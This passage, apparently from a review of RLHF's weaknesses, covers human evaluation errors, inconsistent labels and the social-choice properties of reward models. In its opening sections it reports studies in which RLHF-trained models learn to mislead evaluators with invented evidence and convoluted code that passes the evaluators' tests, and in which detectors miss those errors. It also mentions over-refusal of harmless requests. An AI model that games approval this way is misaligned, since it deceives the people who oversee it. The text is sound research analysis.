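| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as correct | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

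The last row uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result isn't due to the trained model attempting different questions. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Lower effort does not explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programming outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

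Before training, the evidence the model invented was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes contradicted itself. After training, it still invented evidence, but its arguments were more consistent. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests and the earlier model's program failed them, although the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%.

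### How much of the result survives

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard practice, but that claim has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had rarely seen enough of the story to answer. The training program cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing the information needed. The reward models never received the story at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it can't learn to answer correctly. The model in their own reproduction gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers.

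They then reran the questions with the general reward, this time using a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and giving both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. Predicted reward and accuracy now rose together.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing text, but their control experiment does not fully support this. When they restored the truncation and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have helped to remove it. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In programming, the truncation affected about a third of the prompts, so it is a less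 complete explanation there. Wen and colleagues told them that the design limited information on purpose, because real evaluators also lack the time to check long texts.

The bugs don't change the finding that evaluators with the passage in front of them, a financial incentive and three minutes accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. But they do affect what the result implies about ordinary RLHF, because a developer who gives the reward model the relevant text may never produce such a model. The question-answering half is also better evidence about missing information than about hard tasks, because a score computed without the passage can only reward how an answer looks, as in the formula of Lang and colleagues. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained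 on user feedback.

Saunders and colleagues used GPT-3-style models and Wen and colleagues used small models from 2023, so neither experiment shows how often people miss errors made by current systems. The newer rerun suggests that it may be easier for a more capable model with adequate information to earn approval by being correct, at least on questions it can answer. It cannot earn approval this way on questions that are beyond both it and the evaluator.

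### Helping the evaluator

Evaluators can get help with their judgements. A model can write critiques of an output for them to check. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges the exchange. Decomposition breaks a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. These proposals share an assumption, which Saunders and colleagues state explicitly, that judging the help is easier than judging the original output. For instance, it is easier to confirm a bug in a program than to find it.

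Saunders and colleagues showed some evaluators up to eight critiques of each summary, ranked by how helpful the model predicted they would be. With this help, the share of evaluators who found the planted flaw rose from 27% to 45%. On summaries written by the model itself, evaluators found something to criticise in 78% of cases, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. On the deliberately misleading summaries, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while the proportion that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. Most of the extra criticisms were therefore valid, and finding them took little more time.

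The gain is substantial, but evaluators with help still missed 55% of the planted flaws. Assistance may not keep up as models improve, because a more capable model writes better critiques but also makes subtler errors. In these experiments the critiques improved faster. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this in general, and they did not know whether it would last if developers trained both the answers and the critiques by reinforcement learning. Their models had learned by imitating human examples, so they had never been trained to win approval.

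That pressure leads to the main objection to assisted evaluation, that the helper must be trustworthy too. Evaluators in the experiment edited only 15.3% of the model-written critiques they used, so a helper's systematic blind spot would carry over into the labels. A helper trained on people's ratings of its critiques would also be rewarded, like the model it was checking, for producing text that evaluators like. Debate offers some protection, because an opponent with access to the passage could expose an invented quotation. But this works only if the opponent points out the flaw and the evaluator finds the true objection more convincing than the reply.

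Saunders and colleagues found reason to doubt that a model will always point out the flaws it can detect. Their models were better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at writing critiques that explained the flaw to a person, and this gap did not clearly shrink as the models got larger. An evaluator who reads only the critiques will not learn about flaws that the model detects but fails to explain.

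Automatic detectors have a related weakness. Wen and colleagues tried to catch incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On programs from their own RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues also criticize most studies of assisted evaluation for not testing it on subtle, misleading errors, and name Saunders and colleagues as an exception. Developers can check a helper directly by planting such errors and counting how many it reports, but this covers only the kinds of flaw that people already know how to plant.

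## The gap between recorded feedback and human intent

Evaluators who fully understand an output can still produce a label that misrepresents what they want. An evaluator starts with an intent, such as wanting an assistant to give sensible household advice, and forms a considered judgement about a particular pair of replies. The evaluator then expresses that judgement as a preference on the rating screen, and the software stores it as a label. Each step can lose or distort part of the original intent.

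Suppose an evaluator who knows a lot about laundry compares two correct replies to the question about red wine on a wool jumper. The short reply says to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water with wool detergent. The long reply also recommends testing the detergent on a hidden seam and taking a valuable jumper to a professional cleaner. The evaluator wants the assistant to save people's clothes without wasting their time.

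That intent does not determine which reply is better. The long one suits the owner of an heirloom, the short one suits someone in a hurry with a cheap jumper, and the prompt doesn't mention either. After some thought, the evaluator might decide that the long reply is slightly better, because a ruined heirloom is worse than a wasted half-minute. But this evaluator has just read twenty rambling replies, so the short one stands out, and they pick it as "more helpful". The software records that the short reply won, but not why or how close the choice was. The entry would be the same if the losing reply had recommended bleach. If the form had no option for a tie, the software would have recorded a choice even if the evaluator had no preference.

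Some of this loss is deliberate. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe that developers often reduce rankings to a chosen and a rejected reply, regardless of how difficult the prompt was or how good the replies were on average. This makes the data easy to optimise against.

### Labels without a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have worked hard on combining feedback but have rarely checked whether it contains preferences at all. They describe RLHF's implicit measurement model, which assumes that each person has a preference about a reply, that the rating task captures it, and that combining many people's labels recovers the true signal when they disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two assumptions, as other researchers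 had already challenged the third.

In their notation, θ is an evaluator's preference about an item x, which is 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. The recorded response, r(x, c), also includes the measurement conditions c, such as the wording, the time and the order of the options. Developers usually see one response under one set of conditions and treat it as θ. They cannot tell from a single response whether θ was ∅, but repeating the question can help. An evaluator who always guesses between two replies will repeat an earlier choice about half the time. One with a stable preference on 60% of the pairs who guesses on the rest will repeat about 80% of their choices.

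Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Later work suggested that people give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other experiments showed that people construct preferences as they answer. They may choose A over B when comparing them directly but rate B higher, and they respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate".

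Ghafouri and colleagues use this research to distinguish four types of response. The table gives their examples from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In each example, one person rated the same reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

| Type of response | What produced it | Example and scores | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The task demanded an answer and the person had no preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
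| Constructed preference | The person formed a view from whatever stood out at the time | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen evaluators |
| Genuine preference | The person holds a real attitude, though it may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

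The types have no sharp boundaries, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that most labels are meaningless. They accept that comparing two concrete replies is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that evaluators probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They expect more trouble with judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, so feedback may be least reliable on the judgements developers most need for alignment.

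### What the consistency tests measured

To find out how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They searched in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

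The PRISM count is hard to interpret because the two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the others, the evaluator may have scored one reply higher because it was better. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. The scores in these cases still differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

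These 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so they do not show what share of ordinary ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, largely because of how the researchers defined the category. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they were interpreting patterns and could not observe what people were thinking.

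PluriHarms made it possible to test whether rewording a request changes how harmful people rate it. A researcher judged that three of seven pairs of similar prompts were equivalent requests in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in one of these three pairs, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

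On two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of evaluators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out, leaving group averages of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor prompts, 24% changed their rating by that much, and the average shifted too, with 79.6 for one prompt and 64.7 for the other. Adding evaluators would not remove a shared shift like this one. The shift may not be an error, though, because one prompt was about ignoring alarms and the other about maximising power output, and some readers could reasonably find the first more worrying.

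The abstract states that filtering out inconsistent evaluators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Both figures use a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each evaluator in every theme where that person had rated at least five prompts:

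inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of their ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random selection. Most evaluators averaged below 1, so their ratings had at least some structure.

According to the detailed results, the 13-point figure is the 13.19-point gap in harm ratings between evaluators below and above the median ratio, not the effect of removing anyone. The more consistent half gave the higher ratings. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

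For the majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five evaluators for each prompt, and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew panels from only the more consistent half of the evaluators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. They do not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%, and they report no comparison with a random split of the evaluators, which would also change some verdicts on borderline prompts.

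The ratio has a further weakness, because prompts within a theme differ in severity. For example, five privacy prompts might range from mildly intrusive to plainly abusive. A strict evaluator rates all five at 90, for a variance of zero. A more permissive evaluator rates the three mildest at 20 and the two worst at 90, and would give the same ratings again next week. The second evaluator is just as consistent but has a much higher variance. Such cases could explain part of the correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as evidence that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive.

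Ghafouri and colleagues chose these two datasets because, in the more widely used ones, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Both record scores on a scale, whereas most RLHF labels record a choice between two replies, so neither dataset tests the usual RLHF label directly. If an evaluator in a bad mood scores both replies 20 points lower, the choice between them stays the same. Choices can be unstable too, but drifting scores alone don't show that they are.

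Developers could measure this inconsistency cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that, for a task with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Screening raters in advance looks less promising, since age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting the labels would produce a better reward model.

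### Preferences, values and interests

Even a genuine and stable preference may be the wrong thing to maximise. Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of maximising preferences to three concepts with separate histories. Costs come from control theory, where a goal such as minimising the energy a machine uses is well defined and has a best solution. Rewards come from psychological research on animal learning and measure how good an action is. In reinforcement learning, the same action in the same situation is expected to earn the same reward. Preferences are comparisons that people make between options, and philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether they can be measured. People's preferences change with experience and depend on context, even on how a screen displays the options.

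RLHF takes methods designed for costs and rewards and applies them to preferences. A 1940s theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern seems to justify this. It states that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, a numerical function can represent them, and the person acts as if maximising its expected value. One of the axioms rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert and colleagues point out that preferences measured in complex settings may break this rule, and that the theorem doesn't account for uncertainty or change in what people value.

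Lambert and colleagues also list assumptions that RLHF makes in practice, including that choices between pairs can serve as a basis for human values and that preferences can shift over time and between contexts without making the reward a worse target. For example, an evaluator's standards may change over hundreds of comparisons, while training treats each label as independent of the last. They offer a history and research questions but no experiment showing how much these assumptions matter. A model can be useful even if its assumptions are false, so their argument gives developers a reason to test these assumptions but does not prove that RLHF fails.

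Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as basic. They call "preference" a *thin* concept, because it ranks one option above another and leaves out why. Values such as honesty or helpfulness are *thick* concepts, which describe something as well as judge it. On their account, people assess the options against several values, weigh those assessments against each other where they can, and then decide, so the preference is a result of this process.

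The missing reasons matter when a model is used in a new situation. Two evaluators might both choose the short reply about the jumper, one because she values brevity and the other because he thinks professional cleaning is rarely worth the money. Their labels would be identical, but they might disagree about a question on chest pain, where the longer reply tells the user to see a doctor. Nobody could predict that disagreement from the jumper labels alone.

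A preference can also differ from what is good for the person or for others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users, when asked, say they would personally enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Their answers may accurately reflect what would benefit them in the short term, but many of them might oppose such a model once they considered the law and the writers' claims. Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances, so that people in an oppressive or addictive environment come to want what it offers. Satisfying those preferences may do little for their interests.

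Preference data can also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes it as a "static snapshot" that the model continues to optimise for while its users and the world change. Developers can collect new labels to capture newer preferences, as Bai and colleagues did with their weekly retraining, but those labels won't show whether preferences changed because of learning, habit or manipulation.

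Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a learned reward can still work in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework. But they argue that RLHF's developers describe it wrongly. Developers usually ask evaluators how well a reply follows instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than which reply they would want for themselves. The evaluators answer by applying a standard, so their answers are judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". In practice, RLHF trains a model to meet standards for a particular role, and labels are evidence about those standards.

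Even if Ghafouri and colleagues are right that nobody is likely to have a real preference about a polite reply to "Hello", an evaluator can still correctly judge it a good greeting, just as a driving examiner can pass someone without wanting to ride with them. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 are still bad data, since at least two of them must be wrong by the standard. But the remedy may be a clearer standard rather than the exclusion of everyone who lacks a preference, provided developers can say what the standard is.

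### Helpful, harmless and honest

The best-known standard for RLHF is that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers at Anthropic proposed these criteria in 2021 because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned system. The researchers admitted that the terms were somewhat subjective and that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how they define alignment. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that later developers kept the vague terms without defining them.

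Harmlessness changes meaning when it is judged by comparison. The original criterion was that a system should not be offensive or discriminatory. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on AI feedback guided by written principles, a model instead chooses the "less harmful" of two replies, even if both are harmful. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that this settles for the least harmful option and does not address the causes of harm.

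The objection is partly right. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so "less harmful" labels can rank replies but cannot show which ones are acceptable. If both replies in a pair are harmful, the preferred one may still be unacceptable. But training also uses other comparisons. If a harmless reply wins some of those, the reward model can learn to score it above both harmful replies, and the policy can learn to produce it. Comparisons can therefore push a model towards harmless behaviour, though developers need some other test to decide when it is safe enough.

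The same prompt instructs the AI evaluator to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that these virtues can conflict and that nobody has shown that they prevent harm. A polite, friendly response can contain dangerous medical advice. Some harms can't be seen in a single response. A slight bias in career advice may look trivial to one evaluator but matter a great deal if millions of people receive it.

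The criterion of honesty requires accurate information and calibration, so answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that researchers often treat honesty and truthfulness as the same thing. RLHF reduces the human checking needed, so people have fewer chances to catch false statements. A phrase such as "I'm not sure" may be just a likely piece of text, with no connection to how uncertain the model is. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite one study in which training for honesty made models use more uncertain language.

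They attribute the problem to language models' lack of introspection, but calibration would be difficult to teach through comparisons even if models could introspect. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence, and eight are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A knowledgeable evaluator compares each answer with a version that claims certainty, and prefers the certain version when the answer is right and the cautious version when it is wrong. The certain version wins eight times out of ten, so the labels reward overconfidence even though each choice seems reasonable. Developers have to measure calibration over many answers because it depends on how often answers given with the same confidence are right.

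Helpfulness depends on the other criteria and on who is being helped. Under the original definition, a helpful system attempts the task concisely and efficiently, as long as this isn't harmful. A model trained too strongly to avoid harm may refuse innocent requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a process on Linux. Anthropic tried to reduce evasiveness by having the model explain its refusals, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues do not see why an explanation makes a refusal helpful. Other researchers avoid the conflict by having evaluators score helpfulness and harm separately. This makes the evaluators' judgement clearer, but developers must still decide how to weigh the two scores.

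People can mean different things by "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that one evaluator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each could be consistent, so asking them the same question again would not reveal the problem. Their disagreement might look like a clash of values when they are answering different questions. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues warn that data workers around the world also have an incentive to give the ratings they think a largely American or Western client expects. Hiring a more diverse group would not by itself remove that incentive.

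### Judgement, guidelines and noise

Bai and colleagues left the vague terms "helpful" and "harmful" to evaluators' own interpretation. This has advantages, because no developer can list every way a reply might help or harm someone, and an evaluator can notice a problem that the instructions don't cover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about their own ideal of a good assistant. They write that it might once have seemed too vague to build, but that developers can now train a model on people's judgements of what good assistance looks like.

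This defence works best when people share an understanding of the term. Most evaluators will agree that advice to bleach a wool jumper is unhelpful, even without a definition. They are less likely to agree on whether a neutral answer about a politician is balanced or evasive, so without a definition the judgement depends on who is rating.

Written guidelines can narrow these differences. Lambert and colleagues reported in 2023 that evaluators generally receive detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritise, so not all RLHF evaluators have the freedom that Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a similar trend in methods that give the model written principles, sometimes collected from the public. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using examples and replacing one question about quality with narrower ones, such as whether a reply is accurate,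 complete and clearly written.

When evaluators follow detailed guidelines, their labels reflect less of what they value and more of how well a reply fits the developer's rules. That is acceptable if labels are supposed to apply a standard, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, but then developers cannot also present them as a direct record of human preferences. The guidelines also become important evidence of the standard a model was trained to meet. Lambert and colleagues note that developers do not always document or share how they collect and adjust preference data, so outsiders often cannot check what that standard was.

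Defenders can also point out that an imprecise measure can still be useful. An evaluator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. Christiano and colleagues already allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, and a developer could improve the statistical model by estimating that chance separately for each evaluator and each kind of prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and artifacts need different treatment, and that a single noise model would not distinguish them.

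The statistical approach seems adequate for pure guesses, because a model that recognises guessing can give those labels almost no weight. It is weaker when many people respond in the same way to a feature that should not matter, such as a technical term that sounds alarming. A developer has to vary the wording and ask again to detect this. If evaluators consistently interpret "helpful" differently from the developer, varying the wording will not reveal this, and the developer will have to ask them what they thought the question meant.

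## Why a reward model can misstate people's preferences

A reward model can misstate people's preferences even when the evaluators understood the replies, had real preferences and recorded them correctly. The model must turn their labels into one number per reply, and this can go wrong in two ways. The first is misspecification, where the form of the model does not match the way people judge. More labels will not fix this, just as more data will not make a straight line follow a curve. The second is misgeneralisation, where the model fits its labels but scores new outputs wrongly, and more labels do help with this.

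### What a comparison leaves out

Casper and colleagues illustrate misspecification with two kinds of output. Evaluators always judge A to be worth 1. They judge B to be worth 10 on 40% of occasions, but on the other 60% they overlook its merits and judge it to be worth 0. B's average is 4, four times that of A. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry rule turns that win rate into a lead for A:

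r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A policy trained on these scores will learn to produce A. The calculation is the same if B really is worth 10 to four in ten users and nothing to the rest, but then none of the labels is wrong.

The labels record only which output won, so 10 beating 1 counts the same as 1 beating 0. If B's good cases were worth 1.1 instead of 10, its average would be 0.44 and A would be the better choice, but every label would stay the same. The error can also favour a dangerous output. An output worth 10 on 60% of occasions and −100 on the rest averages −34, but it beats A in 60% of comparisons. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons lead to policies with high median performance rather than high average performance. A high median is a poor goal when harms are rare and severe.

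Scores from evaluators would supply the missing information if they were reliable. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that ordinary regression on these scores would recover the average. But Casper and colleagues warn that people calibrate numerical scores poorly, find scoring harder than making a simple choice, and give different scores depending on the order of the examples. One experiment let evaluators show the strength of a preference with a slider, but this required a more complex model of how each evaluator responds.

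### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but that the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the evaluator's identity, a lapse of attention, and the instruction the evaluator was following.

They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers which replies are more helpful, and most customers come from high-income families. These students prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers are high-income and each loses 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant then adds 3.2 points per customer on average, but replies that mention it lose 80% of comparisons,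 so the reward model scores them 1.39 lower than replies that leave it out.

With two replies, the reward model simply follows the majority. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In this setting, an output's Borda count is its average win rate:

Borda(y) = average of P(y ≻ y′) over the other outputs y′

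*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model with the lowest possible loss ranks outputs by their average observed win rate. At that loss, each output's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, and a higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every output any score. Real training meets neither condition, so the result describes what the standard loss favours under ideal conditions.

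This can overrule a majority. For example, a user asks whether to go back to university at 40, and a model writes a firm yes, a balanced list of considerations and a rambling version of the same list. From best to worst, 60% of evaluators rank the replies firm, balanced, rambling, while the other 40% rank them balanced, rambling, firm.

| Reply | Beats firm | Beats balanced | Beats rambling | Borda count | Fitted score |
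|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The balanced reply gets the highest score, although 60% of evaluators prefer the firm reply to both alternatives. An option that beats every other by majority vote can therefore fail to be picked. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. No set of scores could reproduce all the win rates in the table. The fitted scores predict that the balanced reply beats the firm one 58% of the time and the rambling one 82% of the time, but the true figures are 40% and 100%. The predictions match the true figures only on average, at 70%.

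Every evaluator thinks the rambling reply is worse than the balanced one, but including it changes the result. Without it, the firm reply would lead by 0.41. Halpern and colleagues explain that this matters for language models because a model's sampled replies tend to be slight rewordings of a few answers. The learned ranking can then depend on how many versions of each answer the model happened to write.

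Which reply the policy learns to write can also depend on how developers prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model. Under the same ideal conditions, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. The firm reply wins two contests in the example, so it would come first.

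The Borda count may suit a public assistant because it favours replies that most people find acceptable and marks down those that divide them. Critics object that it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the effect by showing that an output's Borda count equals the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking. Information about the grant can't rise above the top of a low-income student's ranking, whether it is worth 20 points or 2,000 to that student. The researchers also warn that a rule accounting for the strength of preferences could cater to whoever holds the most extreme ones.

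The Borda count gives the same ranking as the average when hidden context only adds random error with the same distribution for every output. In that case, the reward model will normally rank outputs by their average value. The two rankings can differ when hidden context affects some outputs much more than others, as it does for the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

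Evaluators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% who like the firm reply falsely claim to prefer the rambling reply to the balanced one, the balanced reply's Borda count falls to 40% and the rambling reply's rises to 50%, so the firm reply wins with 60%. Each false label would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

Some of these defects depend on the loss, which developers can change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues that, when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, Bradley-Terry fitting can rank one output above another even if everyone prefers the second. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that reweighting the loss can prevent this and make the ranking follow pairwise majorities. A developer would still have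 to decide that majority preferences should determine the ranking.

### Disagreement treated as noise

Evaluators disagree often enough for the choice of rule to matter. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three early RLHF studies, including InstructGPT and the work of Bai and colleagues. Some of these rates are for agreement among evaluators, and others are for agreement between evaluators and researchers. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree 50% of the time.

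An agreement rate does not show why people disagree. Suppose two randomly chosen evaluators agree on 70% of pairs. Evaluators might all share the same preferences but choose the wrong reply about 18% of the time, or they might make no mistakes but include a minority of about 18% who disagree with the rest on every pair. Both explanations produce the same win rates, so a Bradley-Terry model learns the same scores from each. The model has correctly filtered out noise in the first case but discarded a minority's views in the second. Developers can distinguish the two only if they record who gave each label.

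Casper and colleagues object that standard methods assume the first explanation, so the majority wins whenever preferences differ. The minority's preference may then appear in less than a proportional share of responses. If 20% of students want to hear about the grant, a chatbot trained strongly enough mentions it in almost no conversations, rather than in 20% of them.

A reward model that follows the majority does more harm to a minority when the same people are repeatedly outvoted. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared each person's choices with the majority's in several datasets. In one, the five evaluators who had labelled the most summaries of Reddit posts disagreed on 49% of the pairs, but each matched the majority between 81% and 87% of the time, so nobody was consistently in the minority. In another dataset, which simulates eight users with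 different reward models, agreement with the majority ranged from 33% to 93%. A reward model that perfectly learned the majority's choices would predict those of the user with 33% agreement less accurately than a coin toss. These simulated users show what could happen to a minority, but not how common such minorities are among real users.

### Rewards that allow for differences

One remedy keeps a single reward model but has it predict a range of scores for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that output a beats output b is

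P(a ≻ b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that hidden context affects the output. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

They tested both on Anthropic's public preference data, in which evaluators judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include the instruction that applied, which made it hidden context. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

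| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed-score version, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed-score version, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value at the bottom 1% of a reply's predicted range, so a reply gets a low score if it looks bad under either instruction. This caution explains the whole improvement, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it used its average score. Using the cautious score lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The test measured how reward models ranked prepared replies and did not include using those models to train a chatbot.

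Distributional models can detect disagreement, but they can't recover information that the labels never contained. With A and B, the model could learn that evaluators disagree about B, but not that B is worth 10 when it succeeds. Developers also have to choose how cautious to be, which means deciding how much weight to give an objection.

A developer who knows who gave each label can fit separate rewards for groups or individuals. A group reward pools more data, but someone has to define the groups, and the reward still averages over disagreements within them. Individual rewards avoid both problems but need enough labels from each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a compromise called low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few shared reward functions and represents each person by a set of weights on them. Once the shared functions are learned, estimating a new person's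 weights takes very few comparisons.

Dong and colleagues compared eight approaches to personalisation on three datasets. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. Training a separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline, and the best method, which combines a personal term with a shared one, improved on it by up to 6%. But personalisation reduced performance on general tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. Two of the three datasets were synthetic, with users who never contradict themselves, so real users may see smaller gains.

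Personal rewards work when each student can receive a different answer without affecting anyone else, as with the grant, but they do not determine what the chatbot should do when one user wants something that harms another.

### Guessing about outputs nobody rated

Even a reward model of the right form would have to score replies that no evaluator has seen. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem using an ideal or "oracular" reward, a function R\*(c, o) that gives the correct score to every output o for every prompt c. A language model that maximised it would satisfy the preferences behind the feedback, and developers could use it to measure any model's alignment exactly. Nobody has access to such a function, and Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that its existence can be disputed. Because it gives each reply a single score, it also ignores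 disagreements between people. Chaudhari and colleagues treat averaging over evaluators as a separate form of misspecification, because the averaged rewards may match no single person's preferences.

A reward model can misgeneralise even if the feedback reveals R\* exactly for every output that people rated. The learned reward R_φ can fit all of those values perfectly and still be wrong on every other output, because many functions fit the same values and almost all of them differ from R\* elsewhere.

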